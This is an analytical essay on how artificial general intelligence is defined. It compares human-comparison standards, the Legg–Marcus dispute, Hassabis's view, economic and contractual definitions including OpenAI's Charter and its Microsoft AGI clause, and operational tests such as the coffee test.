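Most definitions that compare AGI with human beings leave open which people to compare it with, which tasks count, and how consistently the machine must match human performance. The comparison could be with a typical adult, someone skilled at the task, the best person in the world, or all of humanity working together. Two judges may therefore disagree because one is thinking of a chef and the other of a student. The tasks may be purely cognitive or include manual work. The machine may have to match people at every task, at most of them, or only on average.

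### One system, eighteen verdicts

Suppose an examiner scores a machine out of 100 on five tasks and has human scores for comparison. All the numbers here are invented.

| Task | Machine | Typical adult | Skilled adult | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a long report | 85 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 97 | 30 | 75 | 95 |
| Following the plot of a film | 75 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
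| Learning a new board game | 65 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | 10 | 60 | 85 | 98 |

The examiner could reach any of these verdicts on whether the machine is at "human level":

| Person | Tasks | Every task | Most tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | The four without cooking | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Typical adult | All five | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Skilled adult | The four without cooking | Fail | Fail | Pass |
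| Skilled adult | All five | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Best person | The four without cooking | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Best person | All five | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The machine passes six times out of eighteen, and some of the passes are odd. Over all five tasks it averages 66.4 to the typical adult's 56, even though it can barely cook. Its 67-point lead in mathematics more than offsets its 50-point deficit in cooking. It passes only once against skilled adults, by 80.5 to 80, and would have failed with three fewer points in mathematics.

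An average also depends on how the abilities are weighted. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten abilities equally. If the examiner counted cooking three times, the machine would average about 50, below the typical adult's 57, and fail.

People's abilities are uneven too, which is why Goertzel and Pennachin rejected "human-level" as a name for the goal. By contrast, according to the timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, LeCun wanted in 2022 to replace "AGI" with "human-level AI" because even human intelligence is very specialised. The unevenness of human abilities suggests that "human-level AI" would be no clearer than "AGI".

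The "best person" in the table varies by task, since the world's best mathematician is unlikely to also be its best cook. A machine that matched the whole column would probably have a wider range of top-level skills than anyone who has ever lived.

The typical adult is not much easier to define. For a 2014 survey of experts, Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that could “carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human”. A typical human can't perform surgery, so the standard for that profession is either close to zero or, if they meant a typical surgeon, very high. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing machines only with adults who have the relevant skill.

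They also quote the roboticist Murray Shanahan, whose definition compares learning instead of performance. His AGI “can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human”. This fits the way people are general, since many could learn any of a large number of trades but have time for only one or two. The definition doesn't specify how many years of training the human and the AGI may each have.

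*Unsocial Intelligence* explains that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as with individuals, and treats firms, academic communities and countries as ways of increasing intelligence. The best individual score at each task would not capture this collective capability, because a company can design an airliner that no single engineer could.

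An examiner who compares AI with a group of people must also decide whether to test one copy of the model or many. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. One copy might do worse than a university department that all the copies together would easily outperform.

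### Leaving out the body

In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, make jokes, take part in office politics, “grease a car” and “have a fight”. At least the last two need a body. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

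If Mitchell is right, people lowered the standard considerably because machines kept failing the physical part of it. Morris and colleagues don't require physical abilities either, and mention that these lag behind machines' other abilities. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls this omission unexplained, and adds that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones.

The better reason for excluding physical tasks is that a paralysed person doesn't lack general intelligence. Machines' lag in physical skill is a poor reason, because a test shouldn't drop a task just because current machines can't do it. Marcus's kitchen test requires a robot, so a machine could fail it through clumsiness alone. On this view, the test should establish whether the machine could run the kitchen, perhaps by telling a competent person what to do.

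Even then, people can disagree about which tasks are cognitive. Driving takes little strength but a lot of judgement about what other people on the road will do. It was the first example Marcus gave when he and Legg disagreed over the definition.

### Legg, Marcus and the height of the bar

In 2023 Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant “better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks”, counting only the tasks that ordinary people can manage. He thought AGI in this sense was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, and he took this as a sign of how much progress the field had made.

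Marcus replied the next day that it was Legg who had changed the standard. He compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven, and complained that the goal had dropped from the *Star Trek* computer to outdoing "Joe Sixpack".

In his reply, Marcus quoted a 2019 review in which a team at Facebook reported that models exploit accidental statistical patterns in test data “instead of learning meaning”. Companies also don't disclose all their training data, so beating untrained people on such tests might prove little.

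He also listed things that typical people did far better than the machines of 2023: coping with unusual circumstances while driving, answering questions about a film they had just watched, summarising a text without making things up, and learning the rules of a game like chess from a modest amount of instruction.

These are reasons to doubt that machines were close to Legg's bar, but they don't show that he had moved it. Legg's own procedure would have taken them into account. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he would want a very comprehensive set of tests, followed by a deliberate search for things that people can typically do and the machine can't. He would say “we're probably there” only if that search found nothing. A machine that couldn't follow a film would fail. In practice, Legg's rule is nearer to "every task anyone can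 think of" than "virtually all" suggests.

Marcus cited his 2022 bet with Musk as evidence that the bar had moved. Ordinary untrained people could do three of the bet's five tasks but not the other two, which were evidently writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. He recalled that before the excitement about language models, “we all took for granted” that AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

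The bet doesn't support this very well, because Musk needed only three of the five tasks. He would have won with a machine that could follow a film, follow a novel and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as an ordinary person.

What Legg wrote in 2022 is better evidence. Marcus recalls asking him then how he would define AGI. A paper by Morris, Legg and colleagues cites a tweet by Legg that appears to be part of this exchange. Twitter's identification numbers, which encode the time of posting, show that Legg posted it about an hour and three quarters after Marcus's own definition. The paper cites the tweet for the history of the term and, in the same sentence, describes AGI as a machine “able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do”.

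If that is a fair paraphrase of what Legg thought in 2022, he hardly changed his mind, since in both years he compared machines with typical people on cognitive tasks. The later words "better than" are slightly stricter, and "virtually all" is slightly looser. But the paper dates from autumn 2023, when Legg was defending this reading in public, so it isn't independent evidence.

Legg had also said he was happy with Marcus's definition, which mentions reliability, while his own 2023 wording does not. Marcus was right that this is a real difference. But Marcus's phrase "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" doesn't specify which human, and "or beyond" allows a machine to exceed people without requiring it to. Legg could have agreed to the phrase with a typical person in mind while Marcus meant something better, so they probably already disagreed in 2022 without noticing.

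Legg's own accusation, that people were raising the bar in response to progress, is not much stronger. Around 2021 the forecaster Tom Davidson, quoted in New Savanna's *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task “as well as any human”, at no greater cost. In a survey that began in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both of these demanding standards predate the progress Legg had in mind. Müller and Bostrom's standard of a typical human is older still, so a low bar wasn't new in 2023 either.

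### Typical people or Einstein

Hassabis sets the bar much higher than Legg, although the two founded DeepMind together. In an interview published by CMSWire in early 2026, he rejected a suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI was under-defined and that everyone should agree it had already been reached. Hassabis thought nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term, and said there had always been a scientific definition. By his definition, an AGI must exhibit “all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all”. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, this includes inventing a breakthrough conjecture as well as solving one, and coming up with a new theory of physics.

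Early definitions of AGI differed so much that the claim about a long-standing scientific definition is hard to accept. Hassabis also told the interviewer Harry Stebbings, in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, that “we've always been very consistent” in defining AGI as everything the human mind can do, but Legg, at the same company, has not defined it that way.

In December 2025 Legg gave the two standards different names. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a scale that starts with minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Next comes full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and then superintelligence. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after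 minimal AGI, so he and Hassabis could disagree for several years about whether the same machine was AGI. Legg counts minimal AGI as AGI, and in StationLM's transcript of the podcast he introduces it as “my definition of AGI, or sometimes I call minimal AGI”.

The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues for the lower bar, on which a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human. Its reason is that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, and almost all of them would fail a test that required world-class ability at everything. The essay leaves open whether a machine must do everything an average person can, or only reason as well as one.

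This is a strong objection to using Hassabis's standard as a definition of general intelligence. It is weaker if the standard is meant to mark when machines could take over scientific discovery, since average ability at physics would not be enough for that. Hassabis can also reply that he is describing what the human mind is capable of, not what any particular person can do, since the few people who have invented theories of physics did it with the same kind of brain as everyone else.

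### Proof of possibility and choice of values

*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that choices like these are political, social and ethical, and that researchers risk mistaking them for technical ones. It points out that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so whoever chooses the tasks is also deciding which abilities are worth having.

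Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Their claim therefore implied that these skills were less important than translation or writing code, but they didn't explain why.

What a typical person can do changes over time, so a test based on it would have looked very different in 1700. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which people a few hundred years ago could hardly have imagined. Societies have accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach, with less emphasis on growing food, for instance. Lupyan doesn't conclude that today's children are more intelligent than the adults of the past.

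The comparison also depends on whether people may use tools, including AI tools, which Morris and colleagues leave open. They suggest that for judging the safety of a self-driving car, a driver with modern safety technology may be a better comparison than one without it. If the same applied to other tasks, improvements in AI tools would also raise the human score that the next machine had to match.

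Hassabis gives a different kind of reason for comparing AI with humans. He told Stebbings that the brain sets the bar because it is “the only existence proof we have” that general intelligence is possible. Legg made the same point to Patel and connected it with the mathematical definition he had written earlier with Hutter. That definition did not fix the reference machine, and he came to think that the natural solution was to choose weights that emphasise the kinds of environments people live in.

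The existence proof is a good answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't determine which humans a machine should match. It supports Legg's standard better than Hassabis's. One ordinary brain can write a letter, cook a meal and find the way home, so a single system can certainly combine such abilities. No brain has yet combined Einstein's physics with Mozart's music, so although a machine might do it, no human example proves that it's possible.

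Legg also told Patel that he had other reasons for the comparison, namely that matching human intelligence would transform the economy and would matter philosophically and historically. These are judgements about what is important to people, and Legg openly said that he was looking for “what's meaningful to us”. He is closer to his critics than one might expect on whether values enter into the definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* accepts values as part of a definition, but calls for people to state them openly and to give more of those affected a say.

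Once an examiner has chosen a standard, whether a machine meets it is not a matter of taste. Doctors weigh various harms when they decide what blood pressure to treat, but a patient's reading is then either above that level or below it. Similarly, the examiner with the five tasks has to choose between a typical adult and a skilled one, but the rest is arithmetic. Misunderstandings arise when someone announces that a machine has reached human level without saying which human, which tasks or which rule. Legg at least specifies which human he means by using the terms "minimal" and "full".

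## Economic definitions and the charge that AGI was redefined

Economic definitions of AGI measure the human work a system replaces or the money it earns. Any claim that a machine matches people depends on which tasks are compared, and these definitions rely on the choices employers have already made about which abilities to pay for, as recorded in wages and job listings. Marcus considers the definitions a departure, and “even a retrenchment”, from the criteria of flexibility and resourcefulness that he says people in the field had generally used.

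### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an “employment test” in a 2005 article in AI Magazine to replace Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In passages quoted on the Foresight Institute's website, he wrote that programs “must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans”. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

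He sampled twenty-two jobs from a national listing, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since “humans do all of those things”.

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson required only that machines be able to automate jobs, not that they actually do so, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. This was sensible, because whether a company replaces its staff also depends on laws, wages and customers' tastes, which are poor evidence of what a machine can do.

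Such a test is appealing partly because it is concrete. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) recalled that when he proposed general-purpose robots to potential sponsors in the 1970s and 1980s, they would ask what exactly the robot was going to do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. He also expected the prospect of replacing expensive workers to keep research on human-level AI going, although some of his colleagues rejected it as a goal.

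Nilsson argued that human-level AI would imply the ability to automate most paid tasks, and in 2010 he added the words “at least”. The reverse doesn't follow, because machines might do those tasks without general intelligence. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him arguing against special-purpose systems and for “general-purpose, educable systems” that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson had predicted programs of general competence that would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

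In the 2012 article, Goertzel and his eleven co-authors adopted Nilsson's goal as a “pragmatic” one for AGI. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure, so a high-level goal was the best they could agree on.

A year later, MIRI said the employment test was apparently the hardest of four operational definitions, harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar house or earning a university degree. It suggested using a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this was a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster.

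### “Most economically valuable work”

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the systems must do better than people, not just acceptably, but looser because they can leave up to half of the work alone. The definition doesn't mention learning, and only the phrase “highly autonomous” describes how the systems operate.

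The word “most” is ambiguous without a unit. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do manual work for $30,000 a year and 40 do office work for $80,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones covers 40% of the work counted by jobs, but 64% counted by wages ($3.2 million out of $5 million), so it qualifies only if work is measured by wages.

The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If competition between providers cut the price of the office work by 90%, that work would be worth $320,000, while the manual work would still be worth $1.8 million. The same system would then cover only about 15% of the total value. Anyone applying the Charter's definition therefore has to choose which year's prices to use, presumably prices from before machines could do the work.

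Marcus also mentions a version in which AGI would do 80% of economically valuable human work. He thinks OpenAI proposed it at one point, perhaps following the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, but he cites no document and adds “if I recall correctly”. The figure is not in the Charter. A precise share removes the doubt about what “most” means, but applying it still requires choosing a unit of work to count. The system in the example would fall short of 80% by either method of counting.

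Forecasters like definitions of this kind for the same reason as Nilsson's sponsors. Davidson's definition and the survey by Grace and colleagues included cost as well as performance, because anyone who wants to predict wages or growth needs to know when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Counting tasks also avoids some arguments about psychology, because a measure based on concrete performance depends much less on theories about underlying abilities. Mila Staneva, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that when experts rated AI on tests of literacy and numeracy, their ratings diverged because they weren't sure how general a capability they were supposed to be rating.

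### AGI as a term in a contract

The Charter's vagueness about AGI did little harm in a mission statement, but it mattered more once OpenAI had signed a contract that depended on the term. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its “pre-AGI technologies”. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, this was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing the technology.

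*OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that under such a clause, OpenAI would gain by announcing AGI early and Microsoft by delaying the announcement. Parties with opposite interests can't rely on a phrase like “most economically valuable work”, so they have a reason to look for a numerical threshold.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition of AGI the year before. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put these profits at about $100 billion. The sum was therefore a limit on investors' returns, not an estimate of what intelligence is worth. The threshold protected Microsoft from losing the technology before it could generate enough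 profit to pay the early investors in full. Willison also quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to benefiting humanity.

Accounts differ on whether the threshold is profit that a model actually generates, as heise online describes it, or the ability to generate that profit, as The Information puts it. Audited accounts show profit, but somebody has to judge the ability to earn it in advance, and the parties could have disagreed about that almost as easily as about intelligence. The threshold was far away on either reading. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that it did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

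In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or give a definition for the panel to apply. They also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, but its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Fortune (2025) reports that the negotiations had taken nearly a year and that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions.

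In a joint statement of February 2026, which Willison also quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they amended their agreement and removed most of the reasons for having a definition. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, “independent of OpenAI's technology progress”. Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. Nothing in the published terms now depends on AGI, but the companies published only a summary of the contract, and it does not mention the research methods, so AGI may still have some minor role.

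In late July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again. The main change it described, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models, was already part of the April agreement.

OpenAI has also given the term less prominence elsewhere. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) contrasts the 2018 Charter with Altman's new principles, which it describes as more political and more concerned with the present.

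### Replacing jobs one at a time

Marcus lists four ways people have shifted the meaning of AGI. Two are economic, namely the Charter's reference to work and the contract's reference to profit. He also accuses Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of fitting a definition to existing systems, and Altman of writing about the implications of AGI without defining it. The last complaint also applies to the October 2025 announcement, in which two companies described what would happen once AGI was reached but did not define the term.

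Marcus objects to the Charter's definition by imagining companies replacing every job, one at a time, with a separate system built for each domain. He says this would be impressive but not general. His example extends the bundle of specialist programs to a whole economy. It is a counterexample if such a collection would satisfy the Charter without having general intelligence, and it matters in practice only if somebody could build one.

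The collection would pass Nilsson's test, which counts the jobs that machines can do, even if each machine can do only one. It would probably satisfy OpenAI's Charter too, although the plural “systems” is ambiguous. The definition could require the systems to outperform people at most work collectively, or it could require each system to do so on its own, in which case the collection would fail.

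MIRI had already considered a similar collection, which it called a “Kludge AI”, and agreed that it would lack general intelligence. MIRI noted that it would be awkwardly similar to individual humans in being bad at most tasks and very good at a few. Its scores on different tests might even correlate, as human scores do, because extra hardware would improve many of them at once. But it wouldn't necessarily be able to solve a problem outside its repertoire or transfer what it had learned.

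It is harder to say whether anyone could build the collection. Engineers have often found narrow solutions to tasks that seemed to need a general mind, which gives Marcus some support. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. *What is AGI?* suggests that an AI scientist in the 1960s would probably have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built one using what the essay calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance.

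Many jobs can't be handled this way because nobody can list all the tasks they involve. In 1996 Nilsson proposed a challenge, which he repeats in his 2010 history, to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to do whatever people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. He did not think its builders could anticipate every request, so it would have to plan and learn some tasks after it arrived. Even a system built only for this job would need a good deal of flexibility, and home health aides and marriage counsellors face at least as many unexpected situations.

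Marcus's phrase “every single job” also covers the engineers who build the replacements, which is a further difficulty for his argument. A machine that could do their job, and produce a working system for any new occupation, would not be confined to one domain in any useful sense. With that machine, the collection could fill its own gaps, which the bundle behind the switchboard could not do. So if companies automated every job, the result would be more flexible than Marcus allows. His argument works better against the Charter's actual wording, because “most” work can leave out the engineers. A collection that did 80% of the work but depended on people to build anything new would satisfy the definition without being general.

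### One system that can learn the jobs

A defender of economic definitions can accept this result and, following Nilsson's preference for educable systems, require that a single system be able to learn most jobs from roughly the instruction a new employee gets. Such a system would have to be flexible, since it would start each job without a program made for it. It would also need some reliability, because employers expect acceptable work every week, and some resourcefulness, because parts run out and colleagues fall ill. Paid work would then be evidence of the qualities Marcus wants. His own bet with Musk also requires a single system.

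Even if a test requires a single system, engineers could train one large model on detailed records of every occupation in a national listing. That model might do those jobs without being able to learn another, so the examiner would also have to include some jobs that nobody had prepared it for.

Even this stronger definition leaves out whatever people do without pay. Following the plot of a film, bringing up one's own children and settling an argument between friends all take intelligence, but they would count only so far as some job required the same ability. The definition can also exclude a machine for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Roofers' helpers have to climb ladders, and if enough of the economy consists of such work, a brilliant system without a body could fall short of “most”. Nilsson included manual jobs deliberately, but he was defining an aim for a field that also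 built robots.

### Profits and the iPhone

Marcus objects that Apple's iPhones would have achieved AGI long ago under the $100 billion threshold. The iPhone has earned that much without general intelligence, but his objection also assumes that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI “purely in terms of profits”, which is doubtful.

The Decoder's summary of The Information's report contradicts this. In that summary, the contract defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and adds the return of about $100 billion. A phone would not meet that definition because it does not outperform people at most work. The Information's own phrase "only when" also suggests that the return is a necessary condition, not that it is enough by itself.

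The iPhone does show that profit alone is no evidence of intelligence, which would refute anyone who used the threshold by itself. The reported clause has the opposite fault, because it could exclude a system that plainly had general intelligence. Profit depends on competitors, prices and costs as much as on what a machine can do. If OpenAI and a rival built equally capable systems and undercut each other until neither made much money, OpenAI might not have reached AGI by the contract's standard. If the rival then closed down, OpenAI might meet the standard with the same system. A company that gave its system away would also risk falling short, however capable the system was.

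Lawyers often give ordinary words special meanings for a single agreement, and a contractual definition of AGI is adequate if two companies can use it to determine when their rights change. Marcus's complaint has more force when a company uses the term in public, where people will take it to mean something about minds. The Charter is public, but the profit threshold became known only because someone showed the papers to reporters.

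### Was there a settled meaning to weaken?

Marcus writes that the definition of AGI “has been reasonably clear” for a long time and that there has been “a lot of mission creep” since February 2023. He notes that OpenAI described AGI that month as “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”. This definition is cognitive, though loose, and he finds it reasonably consistent with what others had offered.

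The emphasis on learning in the early definitions by Voss and by Goertzel and Pennachin also partly supports Marcus. Adams and colleagues required that new tasks not need reprogramming, and that the environment be open enough to prevent a system from relying on a fixed library of objects and events. They complained that Watson, the IBM program that won Jeopardy!, would need extensive reprogramming to work in insurance, and compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Flexibility was thus a working requirement among these researchers ten years before Marcus's tweet.

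The dates are less kind to the rest of his account.

| Date | Source | Work or money | Qualities of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Acquires and reasons with general knowledge |
| 2002 | Voss | None | Can learn anything, in principle |
| 2005 | Nilsson, on “human-level AI” | The jobs that humans ordinarily perform | None in the test, though he wanted educable systems |
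| 2007 | Goertzel and Pennachin | None | Solves varied problems and learns to solve new ones |
| 2012 | Adams and colleagues | Nilsson's goal | The full breadth of human cognitive abilities |
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| 2022 | Marcus | None | Flexible, general, resourceful and reliable |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | None | Generally smarter than humans |
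| 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft's contract, as reported | Most commercially valuable work, and about $100 billion | None reported |

The Charter is four years older than Marcus's definition and almost five years older than the wording he holds up as OpenAI's earlier and better view, so it can't be an example of mission creep since 2023. Nor did OpenAI move from one definition to the other. Willison found the Charter's sentence unchanged since at least March 2019, and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a later statement of the same mission, uses “generally smarter than humans” in place of the Charter's words about work. The company apparently treated the two as interchangeable, as did at least one reporter. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quotes the economic definition and then explains that OpenAI wants to make machines smarter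 than people.

Nilsson's test is also older, by copyright date, than the book that gave AGI its name. Although Marcus could object that Nilsson was writing about human-level AI, a different term, Nilsson thought that Goertzel's organisation used "AGI" in "somewhat the same sense", and Goertzel and his co-authors adopted the goal for AGI in 2012. Companies did not bring the measure in from outside the field. The idea goes back to the first recorded use of the term, by Gubrud, whose definition was partly about usefulness.

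The economic definitions are not clearly weaker. The Charter covers manual work, which Legg's definition leaves out. It also requires machines to outperform people, whereas being “comparable to” people is enough under Marcus's definition. A flexible system without hands might meet Marcus's definition but not the Charter's, while a collection of specialist systems might meet only the Charter's. Neither definition includes the other, so “retrenchment” describes only part of the change.

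A narrower version of the charge is correct. When the AGI researchers of 2012 borrowed Nilsson's goal, they quoted his call for a general-purpose system that people could teach, and they listed cognitive requirements beside it. OpenAI's Charter kept the goal but left out the teaching, and the reported contract added a financial criterion. Someone who knew only these later texts could conclude that it doesn't matter how a system comes to do the work. Marcus is right that they dropped an idea the early researchers cared about, but wrong that those researchers had all agreed on it as the meaning of the term.

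### The illusion of consensus

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* uses the phrase “illusion of consensus” to explain how people could use the term “AGI” for so long without noticing how much they disagreed. The term appears so often in the press, research papers and marketing that it feels familiar, and people assume that others mean the same thing by it. As a result, they never discuss which goal they should be pursuing.

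This explanation fits the history better than the claim that AGI had a settled meaning or that someone deliberately changed it. Legg and Marcus both accepted a one-sentence definition in 2022, but a year later they were arguing about the standard it set. They disagreed about cognitive criteria, so companies and their profits cannot explain the dispute. OpenAI put two quite different definitions into the same sentence about its mission without, as far as anyone can tell, intending to mislead.

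The paper does not treat disagreement itself as the problem. It compares AGI with privacy and fairness, which people also dispute because they hold different values, and says there is some benefit in arguing openly about them. Marcus criticizes the Charter because he thinks an economic definition measures the wrong thing. The paper objects instead that commercial incentives can lead researchers to adopt a goal with too little scientific or social justification, and that a purely economic measure leaves out much of what society might want from AI.

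Marcus's own criteria would also fall short of the paper's standard. The paper distinguishes eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles and its success on data it never saw in training. It argues that researchers who call generality desirable without choosing among these notions have postponed the real decision. It recommends that the field replace AGI as its guiding goal with multiple, more specific goals.

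That remedy may go too far. People often do useful work on something before they can define it, and MIRI gives numbers and self-driving cars as examples. Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. They offered their list of requirements as a starting point they expected to revise. A loosely defined term can work well enough for such a group as long as its members know the definition is loose.

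The risk is greater when commitments depend on the word. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that their relationship would change once AGI was reached, but they published no test for it. They later tried using a sum of money as the test, then a panel of experts, and in 2026 they tied the licence and the payments to calendar dates instead.

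## Levels and scores: definitions that measure cognitive ability

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed three operational tests of AGI that don't involve wages or profits. He considered them easier than Nilsson's employment test. One was a strict form of the Turing test, in which a program has to convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures. In another, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's house, and in the third, a robot has to earn a university degree.

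### Coffee and a degree

In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never seen before. J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing turned the remark into the coffee test for a 2009 workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee, and described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. In the test, the robot knocks on the door and explains itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots. It finds the kitchen and the coffee, makes a cup to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

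Hall thought engineers could hand-code most of the separate skills, but that combining them would be hard when nobody had set up the problem in advance, because the robot “has to find the problems as well as to solve them”. He also argued that builders wouldn't cheat, because programming the movements for every coffee maker and cupboard would cost far more than building a coffee maker into the robot. The only affordable way to pass would be to give the robot a general ability to learn household chores. He guessed that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could pass in the vast majority of houses.

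The test captures flexibility and resourcefulness well, at least for one chore. The argument about cost is weaker, because a company could let robots practise in thousands of kitchens and copy what they learned to every robot it sold. Such a robot might make excellent coffee but be unable to fold a shirt. To find out, the examiner would have to ask for a second chore that the robot had not been prepared for.

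Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. To pass, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes “in the same way as humans” and get its degree. A degree takes years and covers many topics, so the robot would have to keep learning and remember what it learned in earlier years. Taking classes matters because a program that only sat the exams might pass them using what it already knew.

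Neither test measures how close a failing machine came to passing. A robot that makes good coffee but spills it on the way to the living room gets the same result as one that never finds the front door. Goertzel concluded in a 2014 survey that tests for human-level AGI may be fairly straightforward, but that measures of partial progress were more controversial. Adams and colleagues, who had met at the Tennessee workshop, collected seven scenarios as milestones, including a robot preschool and a contest in learning video games that the developers had never seen. They also listed fourteen areas of competence, because researchers who start from one test environment too easily choose tasks that suit it. They deliberately left the areas unranked and gave no way to combine them into a total score.

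### Five levels of performance

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme does provide an order. Morris and colleagues began it in 2023 by examining nine earlier definitions of AGI or a closely related concept. They discussed Marcus's definition together with the coffee test because his cooking task is a variant of that test. They also found his five tasks similar in spirit to a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, who would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. Both require complicated work in the open world.

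They drew six principles from the nine cases. Two of these determine the scheme's structure: a definition should cover both generality and performance, and it should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. They modelled the scheme on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary.

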